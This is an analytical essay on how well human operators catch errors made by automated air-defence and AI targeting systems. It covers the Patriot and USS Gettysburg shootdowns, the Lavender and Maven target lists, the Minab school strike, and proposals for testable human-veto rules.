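Treating 1 in 20,000 as Patriot's false-alarm rate has two problems. First, only the Tornado fits the calculation properly. The F/A-18 was shot down because of a track that did not correspond to any aircraft, and the number of such tracks depends more on how long radars operate and how much they interfere with one another than on how many friendly aircraft fly past. Second, a flight may pass several batteries, each of which can misclassify it. If the average flight passed ten, there would be 410,000 chances of a mistake, and each battery's false-alarm rate would have to be below about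 0.002% for half of the alarms to be true.

The figures also cover only the missiles that Patriot fired, not all the labels that appeared on its screens. If crews rejected other false alarms, the shootdowns understate both the software's own error rate and the crews' skill at catching its errors.

The crews' beliefs about the system also matter. Suppose that 2 in 11 of its recommendations were wrong, that the reviewer had a d′ of 1.5, and that rejecting a real missile was as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. A reviewer who knew the error rate should have caught about 40% of the errors, while rejecting about 4% of the real missiles. A reviewer who believed that only 1 recommendation in 1,000 was wrong should have caught fewer than 1 error in 10,000. The Army had taught its crews to trust the system without question, which would leave even an observant operator with almost no reason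 to object.

That d′ is a guess, and probably too high for people who saw only Patriot's radar data. The 18% is also uncertain, because with just 11 engagements the long-run share of mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 48%.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the particular engagement. This was in effect an extremely strict criterion. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but it also launched no more missiles. Hawley points out that the approval procedure was often too slow for engaging a ballistic missile. The Air Force was lucky that the enemy fired no more of them.

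### The Gettysburg and the missing friendly signal

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at two of the jets. The first crew ejected before the missile reached their jet, and the second missile narrowly missed. The ships had been under attack from Houthi forces in Yemen that night, and TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes an official who said the strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones.

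The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports its finding that the ship's IFF had failed intermittently in several ways. Link 16, a data network that aircraft and ships use to share their positions, had also dropped out repeatedly. The crew had to reduce the cruiser's radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before the engagements, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own sensor.

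These failures hid evidence that the jets were friendly, and the cruiser's screens showed them as unknown contacts. The published findings do not establish that Aegis software labelled them as cruise missiles, so this case differs from that of the Tornado, which Patriot's software had positively misclassified. As far as the public record shows, people judged the jets to be hostile.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had taken over as the jets were returning and did not know that the IFF was faulty. Such a fault would make a missing friendly reply weaker evidence that an aircraft was hostile. In a hypothetical case, 1 incoming contact in 5 is hostile and hostile contacts never send a friendly reply. If the IFF fails to identify only 1 friendly aircraft in 100, a contact without a reply has a 96% chance of being hostile. If it fails to identify half of friendly aircraft,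 the chance is 33%. Two operators could therefore see the same symbol and rationally reach opposite conclusions if only one knew about the fault.

Expectations aboard the Gettysburg made matters worse. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that people on the ship thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Anyone sure of that will explain away almost any sign that a contact is friendly. The ship had operated with the carrier group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, so it had missed much of the practice that might have prevented the confusion. It had also taken no part in planning that night's strikes.

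Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and failing to voice concerns, and called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The system failed to flag friendly aircraft, and the crew took the missing flag as evidence that the aircraft were not friendly, which is a form of automation bias.

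Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators also decided that people across the carrier group had had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown. Hawley's complaint about hindsight bias might apply to the investigators too. The useful facts are easier to pick out when you already know that the contacts were friendly and can take months to read the logs. But the investigators had one strong argument, that somebody could have stopped the second missile.

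The cruiser Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute. A voice on the radio told it to stop shooting at them. Air Force Times reports that the officer in charge of the carrier group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, and that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored aboard the ship. The investigation found that the admiral commanding the group should have stepped in before the second shot. Several people had the authority to veto the engagement, and some had begun to suspect that the targets were friendly, but no effective order came in time.

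It is unclear whether anyone stopped the second missile after launch. The Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* says that the cruiser stopped it shortly before impact. The jet's crew said that its motor burned out and that it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. Soon after the incident, Fox News reported that the Navy was examining whether the cruiser had switched off the missile's guidance. If it had, the second shot would be a rare recorded case of people correcting a mistaken engagement at the last moment, rather than a lucky miss.

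The cruiser also tracked a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. A crew member may have recognised the aircraft, or circumstances may have changed before the ship could fire. Only the first explanation would count as a catch when calculating a catch rate.

Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected other ships as well as the Gettysburg, and that the service had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting flaws in Aegis. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. Fixing the IFF can raise d′ for everyone on watch. Telling them to question their equipment more would probably help less, because a crew expecting cruise missiles cannot spend long questioning each contact.

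### Two cases from 2026

The war with Iran has added two cases, but neither yet shows how well people supervise a machine. The Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) recounts that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters in March 2026. Software, an operator, or a pilot's failure to follow an agreed route could have caused the jets to be mistaken for targets, and knowing that a highly automated type of weapon was involved would not tell us which.

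On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. Two days later, US Central Command gave the cause as "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. This assessment is preliminary, a full investigation is under way, and it is unclear whether anything hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). Iranian drones and missiles had threatened ships in the area. A tense crew may have misidentified the F-16, but Central Command has not said that this happened or that a machine was at fault.

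The Pentagon also announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" for any engagement of American or allied forces by friendly units. The new term seems to name a cause, but the definition covers every cause, including cases where a unit identifies its target correctly and its missile homes in on the wrong aircraft. The definition also excludes civilians, so the Iran Air shootdown would not count. Anyone who uses these records to measure misidentification will have to sort the cases by cause and add the civilian ones.

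### Why shootdowns can't give a catch rate

Every completed inquiry described here began because something went wrong. If a Patriot operator had noticed that the Tornado was an aircraft and stopped the engagement, the Tornado would have landed, and probably nobody would have convened a board. A catch rate calculated only from shootdowns would therefore be zero for almost any crew, however good.

The number of successful vetoes that could lie behind a given number of failures is easy to calculate. If crews catch a share c of the machine's errors, then each failure comes with c ÷ (1 − c) successes, on average. For the two Patriot shootdowns, that gives:

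| Catch rate | Wrong engagements stopped | Wrong engagements that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 18 | 2 |
| 99% | 198 | 2 |

The inquiries into the two shootdowns could have reached the same findings under any row of the table. Hawley's evidence about training and trust makes the last row hard to believe, but we can't determine from it which of the other rows is closest to the truth. The close calls of 1991 might have shown which one is, but the Army treated them as anecdotes and missed a chance to find out, before its system killed anyone, how often it misclassified friendly aircraft.

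Studying only shootdowns also distorts their apparent causes. Investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown found faulty IFF, poor communication and a crew under strain. To judge how much each contributed, we need to know how common it was on nights without a shootdown. More than 30 US warships took part in sustained combat during the same period, and the IFF problem extended beyond the Gettysburg, so the fault alone was not enough to make a crew fire on friendly jets. Comparing the Gettysburg with ships that had the same fault and faced similar attacks but did not fire on friendly aircraft would reveal more than reconstructing that night again.

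Famous successes such as Petrov's have the opposite bias. Both kinds of story can establish only what is possible, such as a crew approving an engagement by accident or an officer overruling a satellite warning.

### Where the missing numbers might be

Air defence is a good place to look for a real catch rate because militaries know where most of their own aircraft were. They keep flight plans, takeoff and landing times, and position data from the aircraft. Combat systems also record what they display. Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown had tapes from 21 recording tracks and could check the crew's memories against them.

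Analysts could match the two sets of records. For each friendly flight, they would check whether a system ever classified it as hostile, how long the label lasted, and whether a person stopped the engagement or the software corrected itself. They could then divide the number of flights an operator saved by the number the system labelled hostile and proposed to engage, which is the missing denominator. False tracks like the one that led to the loss of the F/A-18 would need a separate count, since they do not correspond to any flight.

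The calculation also needs the real threats that operators wrongly declined to engage, which the same logs contain. A dismissed missile that falls into the sea may not leave as obvious a record as one that hits a ship.

Radio recordings could fill some gaps. The US Navy uses the code word "Bittersweet" for a possible friendly-fire situation. Counting those calls and tracing what happened after each would show how often somebody raised a doubt and how often it reached the person who could act on it. Orders to hold fire, break off an engagement or abort a missile in flight could be counted in the same way. Fighters also carry receivers that warn when radar locks on to them, and friendly batteries trigger some of those warnings.

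The Patriot software tests that Hawley mentions may be the easiest records to use, because the testers know what every track really was. They could report how many errors the operators caught and how many they missed. But tests contain far more incidents than a normal watch, so the operators' d′ would carry over to combat better than their catch rate.

Even a modest collection of records would greatly narrow the range. If records from several campaigns included 40 friendly flights that a system had proposed to engage, and operators had blocked 30 of the attacks, the catch rate would probably lie between 60% and 86%. Militaries could publish such totals without identifying ships or officers or disclosing radar frequencies.

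## Human review of long AI-generated target lists in Gaza and Iran

An air-defence crew has to judge a contact before it arrives. Officers who approve strikes on buildings usually have longer, because a building will still be there tomorrow. Their difficulty is the length of the list. Software can propose targets faster than people can examine them, and simple division gives the time left for each one:

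time per target = (number of reviewers × hours each spends reviewing) ÷ number of targets

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). One reviewer spending 20 seconds on each target could approve 1,000 targets in 5.6 hours, but spending 30 minutes on each would take 500 hours.

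| Time per target | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 targets | People needed to finish in a day, working eight hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 250 |

A large military can find 63 trained people, so it can review a list of this length properly if it chooses to. It can also start before the war. Ten people working eight hours a day for 20 days would have 96 minutes per target. We therefore can't infer from the number of strikes on the first day how long anyone spent on each target.

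The pace is harder to sustain once a war is under way. In *AI at war in Iran*, Harding (2026) counts 5,500 American strikes in the first 11 days, or 500 a day. Reviewing each for half an hour would occupy 32 people every day, and they would also have to deal with new targets that nobody had studied in peacetime.

### The 20-second claim about Lavender

The figure of 20 seconds comes from Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. Lavender marks people, whereas an earlier system, the Gospel, proposes buildings. *Israel’s lethal AI* (Nover) gives the Guardian's figure of 37,000 potential targets.

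Abraham's evidence is the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers who, as Common Dreams notes, were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. In the passage that Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces, they say that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the machine had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

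The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists. It disputes the account of human involvement, saying that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In December 2024 the Washington Post published its own account of the military's use of AI, which some researchers read as contradicting the 20-second claim.

These accounts could all be partly true. A 20-second review at the end of the process is alarming if nobody examined the case earlier, but much less so if an analyst had already spent two hours on it. Practice may also have differed between units or changed during the war. Testimony from six insiders is good evidence that some officers approved targets this way, but the 20-second figure is one person's estimate of their own habit and doesn't establish the average. The military's statement describes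 how the process is supposed to work, so it is weak evidence of what hurried officers did.

Fifty reviewers would need 46 eight-hour days to spend half an hour on each of 37,000 people, but only about four hours to spend 20 seconds on each.

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes. Checking that a target is male can catch only the women Lavender marked. If they made up 1 in 20 of the mistakes, the check would catch about 185. It could not help a reviewer distinguish a man wrongly marked as a militant from an actual militant, so the reviewer's d′ for those cases would be zero.

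Errors at this rate are not rare, so the difficulty of noticing rare events can't explain why reviewers would let them through. By the rule derived earlier, a reviewer who learns nothing about the individual case should approve entries from a list that is 10% wrong only if they consider killing the wrong person less than nine times as bad as losing a valid target. A reviewer who considered it 50 times as bad should reject every entry they had no time to examine. If Abraham's sources are right, the main problem was the policy, and more alert officers applying the same 20-second check would have saved few people.

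### What Maven does

The United States used a system called Maven in Iran. It began as a Pentagon project to train software on drone footage. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after protests and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes Maven as a combination of computer vision, which picks out people, vehicles and other objects in images and video, and the Maven Smart System, which brings drone, satellite and radar feeds together with written reports in a single display.

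Staff can plan an entire strike on that display. The software suggests possible targets, helps to rank them, and works out details such as munitions and fuel. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that this cuts hours or days of work to minutes. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, reports 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Maven supported almost all of them.

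Large language models are one component, and reports disagree about what they do. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's model Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Drafting the justification could weaken a review, because a lawyer who starts from the draft sees the argument for the strike before looking at the evidence. The experiments on advice and time pressure suggest that this matters most when people are in a hurry.

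Air Force Times also cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures measure how well the software labels objects in images. Staff check and filter those labels before anyone proposes a strike, so the figures don't mean that 40% of Maven's recommended targets are wrong. They also have little relevance to a building whose position has been on file for years.

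Such software can also show a commander a target they would otherwise never have considered. Shabibi describes the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, in which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat says they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and people had to work out in a few moments who was inside.

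### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other counts range from about 150 to more than 180. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

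The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. Satellite images show separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school had a website and used social media, but the American target database still listed the site as a military facility.

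In 2019, an analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

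Commanders did receive a more general warning. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, so nobody had to search for them.

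An alert about an old record is less informative than the analyst's note because it marks entries that might be wrong without identifying the ones that are. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 entries carried such an alert and 6 of those 300 were no longer military. Each flagged entry would then have a 2% chance of being wrong, about the level at which someone who considers a wrong strike 50 times as bad as a lost valid one should object. Vetoing all 300 would lose 294 valid targets. But commanders also had the option of checking flagged entries again. Half an hour on each of the 300 would take 150 reviewer-hours, or one day's work for 19 people.

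### Was it the machine's mistake?

Officials and reporters have named outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as the main causes. Outdated intelligence has the most support. According to Just Security, news outlets reported that the preliminary inquiry's main finding was a targeting error that resulted from outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Cohen's sources support the claim that warnings were ignored.

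The evidence on AI's role in the strike is contradictory. In March 2026 officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed the people who compile target lists. Later reports attributed a larger role to the software. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI, old imagery and staff cuts had all contributed, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Erfan's headline overstates this, because the officials named AI as one of several factors and the Pentagon has published no finding.

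Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be right in the narrow sense that software has not malfunctioned if it recommends a site as a naval base because the official database lists it as one. But the software has still passed on a misidentification, and its recommendation may make an old mistake look like a new assessment.

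Staff cuts could also have reduced the number of people able to notice errors in a target list. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended a programme in 2025 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. In February 2026, according to Air Force Times, the Pentagon cut the staff of its civilian protection centre by about 90% and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. In an eight-hour day, one person could spend about 29 seconds on each of 1,000 targets.

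The Pentagon could resolve much of this, but it hasn't released its findings. A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a first report in April. Central Command has held it since then, and an official told Cohen that the delay was because failures going back years needed further investigation. As of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. O'Connor reports that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

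### Many reviewers and one database

Minab is a clear case of correlated errors. If Maven took the site's status from the official database, any number of reviewers could have checked its recommendation against that database and found that the two agreed. Even with unlimited time, they could have confirmed that the coordinates matched the record and that the record described a lawful target.

How much this matters depends on where a system's errors come from. Suppose 80% of the wrong entries on a list come from stale records, and reviewers can detect the other 20% from the file, for example because the coordinates point to the wrong street. A reviewer who catches 62% of the detectable errors catches 12% of all errors. Adding a second, independent reviewer of the same file raises that to 17%. A single reviewer who also checks a current map that exposes half of the stale records catches 52%.

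Reviewers of the Minab target could easily have found independent evidence. Albergotti mentions that an internet search would have revealed the school and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up. Comparing old and new satellite images would have shown the wall and the entrance. Reviewers who saw only a recent image, labelled as a military compound, had little reason to suspect anything.

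The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report of 22 September, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts get more open-source information, and staff must follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the official databases, so an outdated entry may remain there for the next user.

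These changes address the right weakness because they add evidence that the old record lacks. They also give reviewers a new reason to be less careful, since a target without a flag will look as if someone has checked it. Suppose reviewers previously found 30% of stale records by themselves. Even if they stopped looking altogether, flags that exposed 80% would still catch more. The Pentagon has published no test that would show how many stale records the flags expose.

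### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, people did catch a serious AI error before American forces acted on it. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated through the US military during the war with Iran. The report contained a claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

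Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot was wrong, and halted the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

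It isn't known what prompted the check that found the error. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) says that CNN's report does not explain how the error came to light. Schuler describes how the check was done but not who asked for it or why at that moment. Someone may have doubted the claim, or a routine check before boarding may have included the source material. A routine check would be much more reassuring, because it would probably happen again.

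In either case, the officials succeeded by going back to the intelligence that the report was supposed to summarise. They would have learned little from rereading the report. Its familiar format made it look like an ordinary intelligence product, so a reader who knew how often chatbots make mistakes might not have thought to apply that knowledge to it.

The mistake about the ship was also easier to catch than one on a target list, because boarding a ship takes time to arrange and a confrontation with China over nuclear materials is unusual enough to attract senior people's attention. The naval base in Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets, and nothing about it would have seemed surprising. As with Petrov, we can't estimate from this one case how often people catch such mistakes.

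### The defence of fast targeting

In response to the 20-second calculation, supporters of these systems reasonably argue that the final approval is only one of several checks. Albergotti describes how the process should work for a fixed site such as the Minab compound. Intelligence staff add it to a list that Central Command has built over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise the list. Reviewers look at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they see anything odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Admiral Cooper told Harding's newspaper and others in March that a person always makes the final decision on what to strike and when.

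If three stages each independently caught half of the errors, only one error in eight would get through. But an outdated record can pass all three if each relies on it. Some stages are also optional. The Decoder describes target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested it for these strikes.

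Faster software could also leave more time for checking targets. If Maven cut the planning of a strike from two hours to ten minutes, it would save more than 1,800 staff hours over 1,000 strikes, and a half-hour review of every target would take only 500. Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the Minab strike, because it can take in far more information than the analysts who missed the school.

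Commanders decide how to use the time these systems save. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use them to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review the targets. Larry Lewis, whose work on civilian casualties appeared earlier, said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. In Gault (2026), *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross says people trust automated systems more when they are tired, stressed and under pressure to deliver quickly, as most soldiers are in a war.

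Speed and careful review are compatible, as the defence claims, but that doesn't show that the United States or Israel used the speed to allow careful review. At Minab, warnings were reportedly bypassed for expediency, which suggests that commanders prioritized the number of targets.

### Records that would settle the dispute

Both militaries probably hold records that could replace much of this testimony. For Gaza, the most useful records would show when each officer opened and approved each Lavender entry, and which documents they viewed. If the median time from opening to approval was 20 seconds in the first weeks, and nobody had opened the raw intelligence at an earlier stage, then what Abraham's sources said about their own habits would be true of other officers too. If most files showed an hour of work by an analyst before the final approval, the Israeli military's account would be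 much more credible. Times alone could mislead, because an officer may leave a file open without reading it.

For Minab, investigators would need the history of a single target, showing whether the site came from the old list, from Maven or from both, and when someone last compared it with a current image. It should also show who dismissed the warning about its age and whether anyone requested vetting. A record that Maven had raised the site's priority, or that reviewers had skipped a check because the software's output seemed certain, would support the charge of over-reliance on AI. If planners had already chosen the site and used Maven only to assign a missile, the charge would be hard to sustain.

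Measuring how well review works in general also requires records of the targets that reviewers removed. Suppose software proposed 1,200 targets and reviewers rejected 200 of them, 15 because they turned out to be schools, clinics or homes. If a later check of all 1,000 strikes found 5 more such mistakes, the reviewers would have caught 15 of 20, or 75%. The other 185 rejections would need sorting by reason, because a commander may drop a valid target for lack of missiles, which is neither a catch nor a false veto. The calculation depends on the later check, and Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

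## What this means for rules and designs that rely on a human veto

A government that wants a human veto to protect people can require a result, such as a minimum catch rate, or designs that make the machine's mistakes easier to stop. The best-known rules and proposals for autonomous weapons mostly call for human judgement or control, and they don't specify how many errors a person must be able to catch.

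### The American directive and its revision

The Department of Defense wrote its directive partly to make failures less likely and less harmful. The 2023 version requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Both should help someone who has to stop a mistaken attack. But a weapon could meet these requirements without anyone counting how many of its misidentifications the operators stopped, and the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is not quantified.

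On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version.

A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of updating the directive rapidly. He asked what the department would do if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing, or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. One of his six questions was how the new directive will prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from causing friendly fire against American troops. A convincing answer would include how often these systems misidentify friendly forces and how often operators catch the mistake.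 The 2023 directive does not require anyone to collect the second figure.

CSIS wants the department to define the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Target-list software such as Maven could then face the same kind of testing as a drone, even though a person approves each strike. Just Security argues for tighter definitions without an overhaul.

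O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force. The following month, Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved such rules. Authority and responsibility matter for the moral reasons discussed earlier, but an operator can have both and still catch none of the system's targeting errors.

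### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. But international forums still have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

At a review conference in November 2026, seven states led an effort to start negotiating a binding protocol. JURIST, a legal news service, reported that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were opposed.

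*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker during the last night. At around two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. The convention's expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. Løvold thinks that states serious about the problem will have to seek rules in another forum.

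Even if the majority had won, negotiations would only have begun, and operators would still have had no binding standard to meet. Delegations have also discussed asking states to reduce automation bias. Such a clause would not set an acceptable level of bias, so a state could comply by adding an hour to a training course.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", JURIST reports. Since 2021 it has recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limiting the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. An inspector could check several of those limits, such as area and duration, by measuring them. The Red Cross also wants effective human supervision, which is much harder to check because nobody has said how effective it must be.

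### What a testable rule would involve

A testable rule might require operators to stop at least 80% of a weapon's misidentifications while vetoing no more than 10% of its valid targets. Trials would use realistic time limits and roughly the error rate expected in service. Without the 10% limit, an operator could pass by vetoing everything.

Together the two figures set a minimum sensitivity, a d′ of 2.1. An operator with a d′ of 1.5 who vetoes 10% of valid targets will catch only 59% of errors, and telling them to be more careful will not get them through the test. The developer would have to give them better evidence or more time.

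The trial would also have to be large. Catching 14 errors in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that a crew's true catch rate is above 80%, but a crew that really catches 90% of errors would do that less than a quarter of the time. To give that crew an 80% chance of passing, testers would need more than 80 errors, which means over 8,000 recommendations if 1 in 100 is wrong. Pooling results from many operators makes this manageable, but a good average could then hide a few people who approve everything.

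Choosing the percentages would be the hardest part politically, because a government that accepted 80% and 10% would be admitting in writing what share of wrong strikes it expects its operators to miss, and what share of valid strikes it will give up to stop the other wrong ones.

### When a veto lowers accuracy

Regulators might be tempted to require that a human reviewer improve overall accuracy, but the best reviewers of a good machine could fail that test. A veto raises the share of correct decisions only if

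share of recommendations that are wrong × catch rate > share that are right × false-veto rate

The reviewer in the earlier example has a d′ of 1.5 and considers a wrong strike 50 times as bad as a lost valid one. If 100 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, the machine alone is right 99% of the time. The reviewer stops 62 wrong strikes but also about 1,130 valid ones, which lowers accuracy to 88%. The review is still worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about 18 times as bad as a lost valid one.

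*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an experiment in which volunteers judged whether statements were true or false, helped by an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The two kinds of mistake counted equally. When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate were right significantly less often than they would have been by simply following it. They gave the estimate about as much weight as it deserved but put too much faith in their own judgement. To become more accurate, a reviewer like that would need to learn how often they are wrong themselves, rather than learn to trust the machine more.

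Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish two standards for human oversight. The first is that overseers detect errors well enough to reduce harm. The second, called synergy, is that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Synergy is more demanding because the mistakes people introduce also count against it. The reviewer of strikes meets the first standard but, measured by plain accuracy, fails the second.

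### A second source of evidence

Giving reviewers an independent sensor or data source raises their d′, so they can stop more errors and fewer valid strikes. Under most other designs, stopping more errors also means stopping more valid strikes.

If the reviewer's current evidence gives a d′ of 1.5 and a new source alone would give a d′ of 1, the two together give √(1.5² + 1²), or 1.8, provided their errors are independent. The best catch rate then rises from 62% to 70%, and false vetoes fall from 11% to 10%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined d′ is only 1.53. At a correlation of two-thirds, the new source adds nothing.

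A buyer should therefore ask what a new source would show when the first one fails. Smoke that blinds one camera on a drone would also blind a second. A weaker source that fails for different reasons, such as a business directory or a phone call to someone nearby, may be worth more than a second camera. The evidence for this is mainly the mathematics and cases such as Petrov's ground radar and the public listings that showed the school in Minab.

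This takes money, bandwidth and the reviewer's time. Gaube and colleagues add that existing information can be useless because it is hidden, arrives too late or is scattered across several systems. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab site is an example.

### Stopping by default

The system needs a default for when a reviewer runs out of time. Suppose this happens in a fifth of cases. If the weapon fires by default, the reviewer stops 49 of the 100 wrong strikes and about 900 valid ones. If it holds fire by default, the reviewer and the default together stop 69 wrong strikes and about 2,900 valid ones. Holding fire therefore prevents 20 more wrong strikes but also 1,980 more valid ones, or 99 valid strikes for each additional wrong one.

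Someone who considers a wrong strike 50 times as bad as missing a valid target should reject that trade if the valid targets are lost for good. But many can be struck later, and holding fire by default only delays those strikes. A rule could therefore make holding fire the default except in defined emergencies such as missile defence. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose something similar for other reasons.

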